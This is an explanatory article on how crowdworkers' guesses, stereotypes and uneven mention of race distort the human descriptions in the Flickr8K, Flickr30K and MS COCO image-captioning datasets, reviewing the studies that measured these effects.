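# Annotator stereotypes and label noise in crowdsourced image datasets

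## How were the image descriptions collected, and what was assumed about them?

An image description dataset is a collection of photographs with sentences that people have written about them. Machine learning researchers use these datasets to train software that writes a sentence for a new photograph or finds the photograph a sentence describes, and to evaluate the software by comparing its output with what people wrote. Three of the best-known datasets are Flickr8K, Flickr30K and MS COCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context). Annotators, also called crowdworkers, wrote their descriptions, or captions, for photographs from the photo-sharing website Flickr. Annotators are people whom researchers pay, usually through an online platform, to describe or label images.

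When annotators describe pictures, they add guesses that the pictures can't support, mention some people's race or gender more readily than others', and leave out much of what is visible. These habits result partly from how the researchers set up the work, and they matter more because of what the researchers assumed about the descriptions.

### Flickr8K and Flickr30K

The web already held millions of captioned photographs when this work began, but few of the captions said what was in the picture. In *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) explained that people who caption their own photographs supply what the viewer cannot see, such as a friend's name or the place of a holiday, because stating the obvious would bore the reader. Hodosh et al. looked at 100 random images from an existing collection of a million captioned Flickr photographs. They found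 that 67 captions gave information that nobody could get from the image, and another 23 covered only a small detail or were mere commentary.

So the group, at the University of Illinois, paid strangers to write descriptions instead. *Collecting Image Annotations Using Amazon's Mechanical Turk* (Rashtchian, Young and colleagues, 2010) describes the first attempt, made in 2009 on Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The group took 1,000 images from a computer vision competition, PASCAL, and paid workers ten cents to write one sentence about each of ten images. Workers could take part if earlier clients had approved at least 95% of their work. They earned $1.30 an hour on average. The researchers found more than half of the descriptions acceptable. Many of the others were in poor English, missed the main subject, or were fragments or jokes. Others were speculation ("the dog is not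 very happy next to the dumpster"), which the researchers therefore knew to be a problem from the first attempt.

However, the researchers mostly set out to fix the English. They first paid other annotators to judge the spelling and grammar of the sentences without seeing the images, but the majority verdict matched that of three expert judges only 65.1% of the time. They then collected new descriptions from annotators who lived in the United States and had passed a test of forty questions, each with two possible answers. Fifteen questions were on spelling, fifteen were on grammar, and ten were on which of two captions better described an image. The researchers also doubled the pay, to ten cents for five images. A majority of the expert judges now accepted over 97% of a sample of 600 sentences, compared with about 75% for the unscreened annotators.

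The experts behind the 97% figure were judging whether a sentence was good English, and a fluent sentence can still contain a guess. The residence rule, the test and the higher pay were introduced together, so it is impossible to tell which change brought the improvement. Rashtchian and colleagues note that they were not running a controlled experiment.

Flickr8K followed under the same rules. The researchers downloaded about 15,000 candidate photographs from six Flickr groups with names such as "strangers!", "Dogs in Action" and "Wild-Child (Kids in Action)", and picked by hand those in which people or animals were doing something. They accepted photographs of people walking in a park or several people posing, but rejected empty parks and close-ups of one person. The dog group supplied nearly a quarter of the 8,108 images (8,092 in the version that Hodosh and colleagues describe). The roughly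 40,000 descriptions cost $812 before Amazon's fee, or about two cents a sentence. An annotator working at the average speed earned a little under two dollars an hour.

The guidelines asked for complete but simple sentences, with adjectives if possible, about the main characters, the setting or the relation between the objects. They also asked annotators to be concise and to mind their grammar and spelling. *Pragmatic descriptions of perceptual stimuli* (van Miltenburg, 2017) reports that the instructions explicitly told annotators not to speculate. Nobody told the annotators what the descriptions were for. If they had known they were writing for a blind reader or a search engine, they could have worked out what to include, but instead they had to decide for themselves. They also had a reason to find something to say about a dull picture, since *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities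 in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) notes that a client might reject a description that was too general. A rejection could lose an annotator future work as well as the two-cent payment, because access to work on the platform can depend on an annotator's approval record.

Flickr30K enlarges Flickr8K. *From image descriptions to visual denotations* (Young, Lai and colleagues, 2014) kept the earlier images, gathered more in the same way, and reused the annotation guidelines with similar quality controls, which again targeted spelling mistakes and ungrammatical or non-descriptive sentences. Sources disagree about the dataset's size. The paper and the Illinois group's page for the dataset both give 31,783 photographs and 158,915 descriptions, five per photograph. Other sources give 31,014 photographs, which is 769 fewer. One is LIUM's *Multi30k Dataset* page, which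 describes an extension of Flickr30K into German and French. This smaller figure matches the 155,070 English descriptions in that page's training, development and test portions, at five per image.

### MS COCO

COCO's collectors instead searched Flickr for pairs of terms drawn from 80 object categories and various types of scene, because they wanted pictures of several objects in their natural surroundings. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) then used Mechanical Turk to gather just over a million descriptions of more than 160,000 of these images. They acknowledge the Illinois work as a model but report neither a qualification test nor what they paid. Annotators had to describe all the important parts of the scene in a sentence of at least eight words that did not begin with "There is". They were not to describe unimportant details, possible past or future events,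 or what a person might say, and they were not to give people proper names.

This list rules out speculation about past and future events and about speech, but it has no general ban on guessing. An annotator who called two adults a married couple, or a man in a suit a lawyer, would have broken none of the rules. The list also leaves "important" undefined, so each annotator decided what was important enough to include. The explicit prohibitions seem to have worked. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only about 0.1% of COCO descriptions contain real information about what came before or after the moment shown, and they link this to the ban on past and future events. Their later experiment with different instructions for the same images is consistent with that link.

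### Why five descriptions, and what they were for

All three datasets have five descriptions for nearly every image, mainly to capture the variety in how people describe the same picture. Hodosh and colleagues noticed that one annotator writes "man" where another writes "bike rider", and that everyone mentions the rider but not everyone mentions the crowd or the ramp. A system trained on one sentence per picture would learn one person's wording as if it were the only correct one. Young and colleagues also valued the differences in specificity, from "performing a musical piece" to "bowing on a violin", because they could use them to work out which expressions can describe the same event. For grading, Chen and colleagues collected 40 descriptions for each of 5,000 test images, because automatic scores agree better with human judgement when there are more reference sentences.

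The Illinois group first used Flickr8K to test whether software could pick the right description for an image out of a pool, or the right image for a description. Researchers soon began using the dataset for systems that write their own descriptions. The survey *From Show to Tell* (2021) reports that early captioning systems were commonly trained and tested on Flickr8K and Flickr30K, and that COCO was the most common choice by 2021. Research on vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, still uses COCO's descriptions, as in the study by Kamath and colleagues. Most of this work uses the annotators' sentences both to train systems and to score their output, so a system that reproduces an annotator's guess can score better for it.

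### The assumption that descriptions come from the image alone

Hodosh and colleagues wanted what the literature on image libraries calls conceptual descriptions, which identify the people, objects, scenes and events in a picture. They distinguished these from non-visual descriptions, which add background such as the time, place or occasion. They reasoned that the descriptions they collected "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone" because the annotators knew nothing about the circumstances of each photograph.

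The first half of that argument is sound. A stranger cannot write "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", an example from Young and colleagues, and will write something like "Three people setting up a tent". But hiding the photographer's knowledge doesn't remove the annotator's own. Everyone who looks at a picture of a woman with a small child has ideas about how such people are usually related, and withholding the context may well lead annotators to rely on them. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) calls the assumption untested and presents evidence against it.

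Other work had already built on the assumption by the time that criticism appeared. Young and colleagues define the "visual denotation" of a sentence as the set of images it truthfully describes. In practice, they fill that set with the images whose annotators wrote the sentence, or a longer one that reduces to it. When an annotator guesses wrong about an image, the image is still included in the set, and so in what the sentence is taken to mean.

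Chen and colleagues modelled how consistently annotators use a word. They let *p* be the probability that an annotator uses the word when the corresponding thing is in the image, and assumed that annotators never use it when the thing is absent. They then treated one annotator's description as a prediction and checked it against *k* others. Under these assumptions, recall (the share of the others' uses of the word that the new description matches) equals *p*. Precision (the weighted share of the new description's uses that at least one other annotator confirms) equals *pk* / (*pk* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). If *p* is 0.5, precision is 0.5 with one reference description and about 0.97 with four.

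The model allows for annotators leaving things out, since *p* can be well below one, but assumes they never add details that aren't in the image. For example, nearly everyone mentions an elephant, while few mention "bright". Chen and colleagues present this as a simplification and show that the resulting curve follows the real data fairly closely. This fit doesn't show that the assumption is true, because both measures compare descriptions only with each other, not with the photograph. If several annotators make the same guess, it counts as confirmed.

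### Additions, uneven mention and omissions

A scheme in van Miltenburg's 2017 paper separates the possible distortions by whether a piece of information is in the image and whether it is in the description. One Flickr30K photograph shows three police officers around a person in a grey sweatshirt. "Policemen" is in both the picture and the description. Two annotators also wrote that the officers were arresting someone, but the picture does not establish this, as the person may have fallen and the officers may be helping. A statement like this, which goes beyond what the image alone can show, is an addition, or unwarranted inference. The annotator who wrote about "three policemen" did not mention the large metal pole in front of them, which is an omission. The general gap between what is present and what people choose to mention is called reporting bias.

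Uneven mention is harder to spot because every sentence may be true. In an example from Rashtchian and colleagues, five screened annotators describe a woman with two birds perched on her, and only one calls her Asian. None of the five descriptions is wrong. A distortion appears only if, across many pictures, annotators mention the race of Asian or black people but not that of white people. Linguists call this selective mention "marking", and annotators treat the unmarked group as the default.

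To find an addition, someone has to check the description against the picture. Finding uneven mention requires comparing how annotators describe different groups, and finding an omission requires comparing the description with a fuller record of what the picture contains.

### Random noise and noise that depends on the image

Engineers usually treat all such mismatches between the recorded label and the image as label noise, and many of their remedies rely on the noise being random. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) explains why this describes annotators poorly. What they mention depends on the particular image. They mention a bicycle when it matters to the scene and ignore it when it stands in the background, and they mention that a motor scooter is yellow but not that a banana is. Collecting more labels does not average out this kind of noise.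 The simplest noise models miss it because they assume an error is equally likely whatever the true label. More refined models let the error rate vary with the true label, so that annotators might miss bicycles more often than buses, but still treat every picture of a bicycle alike.

Suppose, for example, that five annotators must label a photograph of a doctor in plain hospital scrubs as either "doctor" or "nurse", and the majority decides. Suppose first that the errors are slips, such as a misread question or a wrong click, and that each annotator errs independently with probability 0.2. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err, which has a probability of 0.051 + 0.006 + 0.0003, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%.

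Now suppose that the doctor is a woman, and that a stereotype leads each annotator to answer "nurse" with probability 0.6. The same sum gives 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, so the majority is wrong about 68% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. With 25 annotators, slips make the majority wrong less than 0.1% of the time, but the stereotype makes it wrong about 85% of the time. This can happen without the annotators conferring, as long as they bring the same expectation to the picture.

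Adding annotators makes the majority label more reliable only when a stereotype misleads each annotator with probability below one half. At a probability of 0.4, a majority of five would still be wrong 32% of the time, but more annotators would reduce the error. This fits the expectation of van Miltenburg and colleagues that collecting several descriptions per image will soften the occasional extreme guess, while common guesses remain an open problem. It also counts against the way Rashtchian and colleagues first framed speculation, partly as a threat to consistency, because five annotators who make the same wrong guess are consistent.

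Flickr30K and COCO keep all five descriptions of each image instead of choosing one by vote. If six in ten annotators would write "nurse" for a photograph, on average three of its five reference descriptions contain the word, and a captioning system that produces it gets credit for the match.

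## What do annotators add that the picture does not show?

Photograph 8063007 in Flickr30K shows a blond young woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, standing indoors and looking at each other. One annotator wrote roughly that, but the other four added a story about work. Of those four, one wrote that a worker "is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", and another that a manager is talking to an employee about job performance. A third called the woman "hot" and wrote that her boss was criticising her, and the fourth wrote that employees of Sonic, an American fast-food chain, were talking about work.

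Van Miltenburg's 2016 critique of Flickr30K opens with this image. Two of the five descriptions present the woman as the subordinate, and none presents her as the boss. But a photograph can't show what two people are discussing, and a man's crossed arms don't establish that he is somebody's boss. Van Miltenburg worried less about annotators disagreeing than about a shared stereotype making the data consistently wrong.

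But one image can't show that gender prompted the guess. The man's crossed arms might have suggested authority no matter who stood opposite him. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need similar photographs with the man and woman's roles reversed, and the 2016 paper doesn't make that comparison.

### Six kinds of unwarranted inference

Van Miltenburg distinguishes unwarranted inferences like these from linguistic bias, a systematic difference in word choice that depends on the social group of the person described. For example, annotators mention the ethnicity of black and Asian babies far more often than that of white babies. After inspecting part of Flickr30K, van Miltenburg sorted the unwarranted inferences into six kinds.

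| Kind | What is in the picture | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A man and a woman facing each other | A manager is discussing job performance |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person | The person is African-American, wherever the photograph was taken |
| Event | People sitting in a gym | They are watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastening a climbing harness | He is doing it to have some fun |
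| Relation | Older people with children around them | They are the children's parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop | He is a graphics designer |

The scheme classifies annotators' statements rather than the pictures themselves, so one picture can have statements in several categories. For example, annotators described the young people in one photograph as friends (relation) and as students (status).

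The guesses also differ in how likely they are to be right. People sitting in a gym may well be watching a game, and adults with children often are their parents. "Graphics designer" is less likely to be right, since a workshop would suit many trades. Even a true inference can be unwarranted, because the definition concerns what the picture can establish.

Not all six kinds depend on stereotypes about groups of people. The guess about the gym comes from what usually happens in gyms. Guesses about goals may have another source. Psychologists have found that people offer more explanations for behaviour that defies a stereotype, and some annotators explained a great deal. One saw a picture of a woman dancing and wrote that a school was holding a special event about how American culture treats other cultures at parties. Van Miltenburg suggests that surprise could prompt such explanations but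 did not test the idea.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues later found the same sorts of guesses in Dutch and German descriptions, so they are not peculiar to American annotators.

### Why annotators guess when the instructions forbid it

*Talking about other people* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2018) points out that the Flickr30K instructions included the line "Do not make unfounded assumptions about what is occurring". But the word "unfounded" leaves room for judgement. An annotator who sees crossed arms and a stern face may feel that "scolded" is well founded.

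Van Miltenburg proposed in 2017 that annotators guess because they don't know what the descriptions are for and so provide as much information as possible. *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, 2020) reports some anecdotal support for this, a colleague's observation that the annotators who wrote German descriptions for Multi30K discussed the purpose of the task on online forums. The paper also suggests that annotators guess because people can hardly describe an image without interpreting it, and interpreting it often means filling in missing details.

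If annotators guess because they don't know what the task is for, telling them should remove many of the guesses, but if guessing is part of seeing what a picture is about, some will remain under any instructions. The 2017 paper described an experiment to test the first explanation but did not report results.

### How researchers find the guesses

Researchers have done most of the searching by eye. Van Miltenburg built a browser tool that displays each image beside its five descriptions, with buttons for the next image or a random one, and looked through the dataset for patterns.

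Researchers can also use software to tag each word's part of speech, then list the adjectives that annotators attach to a given noun. This works better for finding traits that annotators mention unevenly than for finding guesses. The list will show that annotators write "Asian baby" more often than "white baby", but not whether the woman in a particular picture is the baby's mother.

A third method uses *Flickr30k Entities* (Plummer, Wang and colleagues, 2015), which extends the dataset by linking phrases that refer to the same person or thing across an image's five descriptions. Software first cut the sentences into short noun phrases, such as "a man" and "an orange hat". Annotators then looked at the image with two of its descriptions and judged whether a phrase from one referred to the same thing as a phrase from the other. Once they had matched two phrases, they needed to compare a new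 phrase with only one of them. In a trial on 200 images, even with some follow-up checks, this shortcut took about a third fewer comparisons than judging every pair.

Other annotators checked the groups that contained more than one phrase and rejected 9.8% of them, and Plummer and colleagues then split up the rejected groups. The finished dataset has 513,644 phrases in 244,035 groups. Plummer and colleagues found errors in fewer than 1% each of the phrases and the groups, although about 8% of images contain at least one error.

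Van Miltenburg turned these groups into a network, linking any two phrases that annotators had used for the same thing, and then used Louvain clustering, a standard algorithm, to find sets of phrases with many links to each other and few to the rest. One set contains expressions for beards, including "a scruffy beard", "a bubble beard" and "red facial hair". The network could also bring together "a blond girl" and "a worker", which would help a researcher notice where one annotator described a person's appearance and another assigned a role.

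The links don't show which phrase is justified, because Plummer and colleagues asked only whether two phrases referred to the same person. "A bald man" and "her boss" can be a correct match even if the man is nobody's boss. The groups also contain only noun phrases, so they miss guesses that an annotator expressed with a verb, such as "scolded".

Van Miltenburg concluded that automatic detection is difficult because a phrase can be biased in so many ways. A list of suspicious words would not be enough, since the same word can be justified in one picture and a guess in another. "Firefighter", for example, is reasonable for someone in the right uniform. The 2017 paper contrasts labels like this, which are based on a person's appearance, with labels such as "neighbor" and "orphan", which depend on the person's situation. "Civilian" depends on both, since it fits someone without a uniform standing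 among soldiers. A detector would have to recognise what is in the picture and then judge whether it justifies the label.

### What negations reveal about expectations

Negations are much easier to search for. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) searched Flickr30K for words such as "not", "no" and "without", and a few verbs such as "lack" and "miss". They found 896 sentences (0.56% of the descriptions), of which 31 were false positives. The same search in COCO gave 0.54%. The search did not cover words such as "shirtless", so annotators mention absences more often than these figures suggest.

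An annotator who mentions something missing from a picture probably expected it to be there, since any picture lacks countless things. One Flickr30K annotator wrote that a little boy was "eating pie without utensils". The description may be accurate, but it also reveals a belief that people should eat pie with utensils. Van Miltenburg contrasts this with a description of "a girls basketball game", whose annotator may have thought of basketball as a male sport or may have been adding a helpful detail.

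Van Miltenburg and colleagues sorted the negations by what they deny:

| Use of the negation | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something is noticeably absent | 488 | A man playing tennis without a shirt |
| An action is not happening | 90 | Nobody is stopping to help a woman who has fallen |
| Quotation or idiom | 71 | A tattoo that reads "no regrets" |
| Comment on the task | 40 | "I don't see a picture" |
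| Someone lacks an attitude | 36 | A man on a panel is not enjoying the speech |
| Something is outside the frame | 26 | People are photographing a landmark that is not visible |
| Something lacks a property | 25 | Buildings are not yet finished |
| Someone is preventing an event | 21 | A girl holds a vine so that she won't fall into the water |
| Other | 66 | A boy has an umbrella although it is not raining |

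Two of the authors classified the sentences and agreed on 77% of them, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. Here *c* must be about 0.30, which is high because more than half of the sentences belong to one category. A kappa of 0.67 indicates that the categories are fairly repeatable, at least for people who helped devise them. It doesn't test whether negations come from expectations, a claim that van Miltenburg and colleagues took from earlier research on language.

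Many of the negations are about clothes, with 32% of the total describing people without shirts and another 7% people without shoes. These sentences are good evidence that annotators compare pictures with a norm, but they are of little use for studying stereotypes of women or ethnic groups. Some of the rarer uses are themselves unwarranted inferences. The annotator who mentioned an unseen landmark had guessed what the people were photographing, and the one who wrote about the panel had guessed how a man felt about a speech.

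When one annotator used a negation to describe an image, the others usually did not. Among the Flickr30K images with a negation in at least one of their five descriptions, 86% have it in only one. The paper gives 72% for COCO, but that figure divides the number of images by the number of sentences. The paper's own counts give 86% for COCO too.

### The range of labels for people

*Talking about other people* looked at how many properties annotators consider when they refer to a person. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen started with the 19,634 distinct labels for people in Flickr30K Entities. These were too many to sort by hand, so they kept the 5,526 that ended in "girl", "boy", "woman", "man", "female", "male" or a plural of these. Correcting typing errors and removing irrelevant words left 3,401. They sorted the words in these labels into categories, used a simple grammar to match each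 label to the categories ("African-American young man" combines ethnicity and age), and repeated both steps until they could match no more labels. About 10% of the labels still had no full match.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues ended up with 20 categories. Many concern things a camera can record, such as hair, height, clothing and glasses. But annotators also went beyond these, labelling people by religion ("Amish", "Hindu"), occupation ("bartender"), mood ("pensive"), social group ("unemployed", "middle class") and temporary state ("extremely drunk"). They also judged people's looks and style, with words such as "ugly" and "tacky looking".

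A photograph may justify using a category in some cases but not in others. A nun's habit is good evidence of religion, but a photograph could hardly show that someone is unemployed. Van Miltenburg and colleagues argue that software that described religion, weight or social group would probably do more harm than good. They also warn that agreement among annotators doesn't make a label true. Their example is a system by Song and colleagues that predicts how people will rate a face for traits such as responsibility or emotional stability. The ratings record people's impressions, which may not match what the person in the photograph is like.

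The list of 20 is probably too short. The selection kept only labels that end in a gendered noun, so it dropped "boss", "employee" and "graphics designer", labels that carry many of the guesses about occupation and relation. In a follow-up, *How do image description systems describe people?*, van Miltenburg (2020) added nouns for occupations and social roles and merged the scheme with one for another dataset, which brought the number of modifier categories to 40. The paper also acknowledges that a single annotator developed the taxonomy, so another person might draw the lines elsewhere. Neither version gives the share of descriptions in each category, so readers can't tell how often annotators used labels such as "unemployed".

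### How common are the guesses?

The 2016 paper shows that unwarranted inferences exist in Flickr30K and describes the kinds, but it doesn't estimate a rate either. Its examples can't be turned into a percentage because van Miltenburg found them by browsing for interesting patterns. A proper estimate would need a random sample of descriptions and a definition of "inference" that different people apply in the same way.

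Researchers have come closer to this with other images. For *Face2Text* (Gatt, Tanti and colleagues, 2018), 185 unpaid volunteers wrote 1,400 descriptions of 400 close-up photographs of public figures' faces. Members of the research team judged a subset and found that, excluding descriptions unrelated to the image, 46% contained something inferred from outside it. One volunteer described a man's face with just the word "criminal", while another thought the same man was struggling with an administrative problem.

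However, the judges had trouble agreeing on what counted as an inference. On 20 descriptions that all of them read, kappa was 0.48 for inference, compared with 0.71 for physical attributes and 0.87 for emotional state. Some judges treated age as a physical feature and others as an inference, and they also disagreed about nationality. The 46% could therefore change considerably under a stricter or looser definition. The task also encouraged guessing more than Flickr30K's did, because Gatt and colleagues gave minimal instructions to encourage variety and allowed up to 500 characters for a single face.

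*How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) used 597 portraits with almost no context. The people had neutral expressions and wore the same grey T-shirt against a white background. Paid annotators in India and the United States described each portrait in ten words or short phrases. About half of the sets of ten (51% in India and 55% in the United States) included at least one abstract tag, meaning a judgement, a personality trait or an emotion, but only 5% of first tags in India and 3% in the United States were abstract.

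Some of that rise is automatic, since a set of ten tags has ten chances to include an abstract one. But if every tag were as likely to be abstract as the first, and independent of the others, only about 40% of the Indian sets and 26% of the American sets would contain an abstract tag. Annotators therefore used abstract tags more often as they went on. This fits the idea that people start to interpret once they run out of obvious things to say, but it doesn't prove it.

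These rates don't carry over to Flickr30K, whose annotators wrote one sentence about a whole scene. The worked example may also have raised these rates. *Social B(eye)as* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2019), which describes the same data collection, reports that the instructions showed a man with a camel and included "love" and "traveler" among the sample answers. Annotators who copied the example would have thought interpretation was part of the job.

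### Should the guesses stay in the data?

Julia Hockenmaier, who led the work on Flickr30K, told the news site Motherboard in 2016 that the aim had been to collect factual descriptions, and that it would not be surprising if some conveyed stereotypes. In the paper that exposed the annotators' guesses, Van Miltenburg argued against deleting them, although deletion is the obvious remedy given Flickr30K's aim.

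One of Van Miltenburg's reasons for keeping annotators' guesses in the dataset was that they are part of how people describe pictures, so removing them would make the dataset less representative of real descriptions. Another was that the guesses could help a system interpret what people say, for example by learning that a speaker who mentions a "baseball player" probably means a man. Van Miltenburg also suggested that models could learn two separate layers, one for what is in the image and one for how it compares with people's everyday expectations.

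The argument about interpretation is reasonable, but it supports keeping the sentences as a record of how people talk, not treating them as correct answers for software that writes descriptions. Van Miltenburg accepted that stereotypes might be a problem in that use. The two-layer proposal is hard to carry out because nothing in Flickr30K marks which words are guesses. By 2020 van Miltenburg had concluded that the unwarranted inferences made the data unreliable for evaluation. The two positions are compatible, because a guess can be informative about the person who made it and still be a bad standard for evaluating software.

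Some newer evaluations are strict about inferences. When comparing machine-written captions, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a large collection of web images, counts an unverifiable inference as a hallucination unless visible text or symbols clearly support it. By that standard, a company logo on a uniform could justify calling people "Sonic employees", but not saying that they were talking about work.

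## Whose race or ethnicity do annotators mention?

Researchers can detect marking, the habit of stating race for some groups but not others, only by comparing groups. To measure it, they need to know how many people of each group are in the pictures, including those whose race nobody mentioned.

### Why people spell out the unexpected

The usual explanation for marking comes from research on stereotypes in everyday language. Beukeboom and Burgers (2019) reviewed this research in *How Stereotypes Are Shared Through Language* and found across studies that people describe what they expect differently from what surprises them.

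Adjectives are the simplest case. People say "female surgeon" and "male nurse", but rarely mention the person's sex when it fits the traditional role. Similarly, a phrase such as "tough woman" puts the person in a subcategory of exceptions, which lets the speaker go on believing that women in general are not tough.

Negations can also reveal an expectation. Saying "the garbage man was not stupid" instead of "the garbage man was smart" suggests that the speaker expected him to be stupid. Beukeboom and Burgers call this the negation bias. Such a sentence can pass the stereotype on to the listener even though it reports an exception.

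Explaining behaviour that defies a stereotype fits the same pattern. People might say that a man is crying because he has had a rough day, but see less need to give a reason when a woman cries. They also tend to use more abstract words for behaviour they expect, saying that the woman "is emotional" but the man "is crying". This is called the linguistic expectancy bias. Experiments in *How do we communicate stereotypes?* (2001) found that it affects listeners, who were more likely to attribute behaviour to a person's character when the message matched the speaker's expectations.

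This theory fits occupations better than it fits race. People stereotype surgeons as men, but they have no comparable stereotype of babies as white. The theory can explain why annotators would write "black baby" but not "white baby" only if we add that they take white as the default for a person in a photograph. Beukeboom and Burgers discuss a rule of conversation that could produce this result, under which speakers leave out what they think the listener already assumes and point out what is new. But they present it as a possible source of bias that researchers had not yet studied in connection with stereotypes.

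In conversation, by contrast, people usually spend more time on information that fits a stereotype, partly because it helps them get along with the listener. This tendency can reverse when the speaker aims to inform. Annotators who describe a picture for a stranger are probably informing more than chatting, but nobody told them what the descriptions were for, so the theory alone can't predict what they will do.

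Most of the experiments in the review used isolated, artificial sentences. Image descriptions let researchers test sentences that people wrote for another purpose. So far these tests have mainly covered adjectives, because van Miltenburg and colleagues did not sort Flickr30K's negations by who was in the picture.

### Babies in Flickr30K

While browsing Flickr30K, van Miltenburg noticed that annotators seemed to mention a baby's race only if the baby was black or Asian, and checked this by searching the descriptions for "baby" preceded by "Asian", "white", "black", "African-American" or a word ending in "skinned". The search found 14 images, including two false positives in which "white" described a baby stroller.

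For each of the other 12 images, van Miltenburg counted how many of the five descriptions mentioned race. The averages were 60% for Asian babies, 40% for black babies and 20% for white babies. An image was included only if at least one annotator had mentioned race, so no group could average below 20%. In each of the few included images of white babies, exactly one of the five annotators mentioned race. The averages therefore don't measure how often annotators mention race across all images of babies.

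Measuring how often annotators mention race in general requires including the images where nobody did. Van Miltenburg sorted all 697 images with "baby" in a description by hand. Of these, 504 showed white babies, 66 showed Asian babies and 36 showed black babies. There was no baby in 73 images, and 18 fitted none of the groups.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images of babies | 504 | 66 | 36 |
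| Images in which the search found a mention of race | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Share of all images | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| Descriptions that mention race, as a share of all descriptions | 0.2% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| The same share, counting only the 12 images with a mention | 20% | 60% | 40% |

In the fuller count, annotators leave race out of most descriptions of every group, and black babies replace Asian babies as the group whose race they mention most often. The 60% for Asian babies still suggests that when one annotator found a baby's Asian appearance worth mentioning, others often agreed. But that figure comes from three photographs, and van Miltenburg also counted descriptions that mentioned the mother's race instead of the baby's.

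These numbers are small enough for chance to matter. If annotators were equally likely to mention race in pictures of black and white babies, a gap this large in the same direction would appear only about 0.2% of the time. For Asian and white babies, it would appear about 5% of the time. So the difference between black and white babies is fairly convincing, but the one between Asian and white babies could be luck. Both percentages somewhat understate the role of chance, because van Miltenburg noticed the pattern before counting it in the same data.

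The search would also have missed some mentions. It required the racial word to come directly before "baby", so it could overlook "an Asian woman with her baby". It could also overlook "a Chinese baby". Van Miltenburg proposed repeating the count for older children and adults, which would give larger numbers.

Even a well-established difference in how often annotators mention race or ethnicity would not show that they are prejudiced. About 83% of the babies that van Miltenburg assigned to one of the three groups are white, and a rare feature distinguishes one picture from another better than a common one. This may explain why annotators mention the race or ethnicity of some babies. Whatever the reason, anyone who reads or learns from the descriptions comes to take "baby" to mean a white baby unless the annotator specifies otherwise.

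### Racial words in COCO

COCO is large enough for a firmer comparison, but its creators did not record the race of the people in its photographs. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) therefore paid annotators to label 28,315 people in 15,762 images from COCO's validation set. The researchers chose people who took up enough of the picture for an annotator to have a reasonable chance of judging them.

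For each person, three annotators chose a gender, male or female, and a skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). They could answer "unsure" to either question. Zhao and colleagues took the majority answer and grouped skin tones 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. To check quality, they mixed 5 images with known answers into each batch of 50 and accepted work only from annotators who got these right.

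The labels record perceived gender and skin tone, and the people in the photographs might describe themselves differently. The annotators were mostly white, although Zhao and colleagues found that annotators' race made little difference to how much they disagreed about skin tone. By these labels, 61.0% of the people had lighter skin and 8.1% had darker skin, and the labels for the rest were unsure or disputed. Only 226 images, or 1.4%, were labeled as showing darker-skinned women.

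Zhao and colleagues searched the descriptions of COCO's training images for words such as "white", "Caucasian", "Black", "African", "Asian" and "Hispanic". They read the ambiguous cases themselves, since "white" more often describes a plate or a wall than a person. They estimate that annotators used a racial word for 0.03% of people who appear white and 0.54% of people who appear Black, a rate 18 times as high.

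The ratio is large, but both rates are small. About 50 in ten thousand descriptions of Black people would mention race, compared with about 3 in ten thousand for white people. The rates are also approximate, because Zhao and colleagues labelled people in the validation images but searched the descriptions of the training images, so they had to assume that the two sets contain the same mix of people.

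When annotators mentioned that someone was white, they also mentioned a person of another race in the same sentence 26.9% of the time, as in "the white woman and Black woman". This fits the idea that annotators treat white as the default, since they would still need the word to tell two people apart.

The study provides much less evidence about other groups. Its scale from light to dark skin can't identify Asian people, whose skin tones fall on both sides of the dividing line, so there is no comparable rate for them. In Flickr30K, Asian babies were one of the two groups whose race or ethnicity annotators seemed to mention.

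#### Slurs and insults

Zhao and colleagues also compared the descriptions with a list of profane words and found 1,691 instances, in 0.40% of the sentences. These included racial slurs as well as sexist and homophobic language. The words had evidently passed the checks on COCO's descriptions. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many were racial slurs.

Counts like this depend heavily on how researchers treat words with several meanings. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) looked for demeaning words in the human descriptions of 17,360 COCO images. They found 58 descriptions with such a word when they took each word in its most common sense, 13 when they counted only words that are demeaning in every sense, and 2,492 when one demeaning sense was enough. These totals are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, who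 used a general list of profanity rather than lists of demeaning terms for people.

#### Do the other words differ too?

Annotators might also describe lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people differently in sentences that never mention race. A simple comparison of descriptions can't show this, because the photographs differ too. In COCO, lighter-skinned people appear more often with indoor objects such as sinks and potted plants, and darker-skinned people appear more often outdoors and with vehicles. Descriptions of the two groups would therefore contain different words even if every annotator were unbiased.

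Zhao and colleagues covered the people in each image with a flat colour and used software to pair each image of a darker-skinned person with a similar scene containing a lighter-skinned person. They kept the most similar 40% of pairs, which left 876 images. Another program that saw only these masked scenes could not tell whether the people in them were darker-skinned or lighter-skinned.

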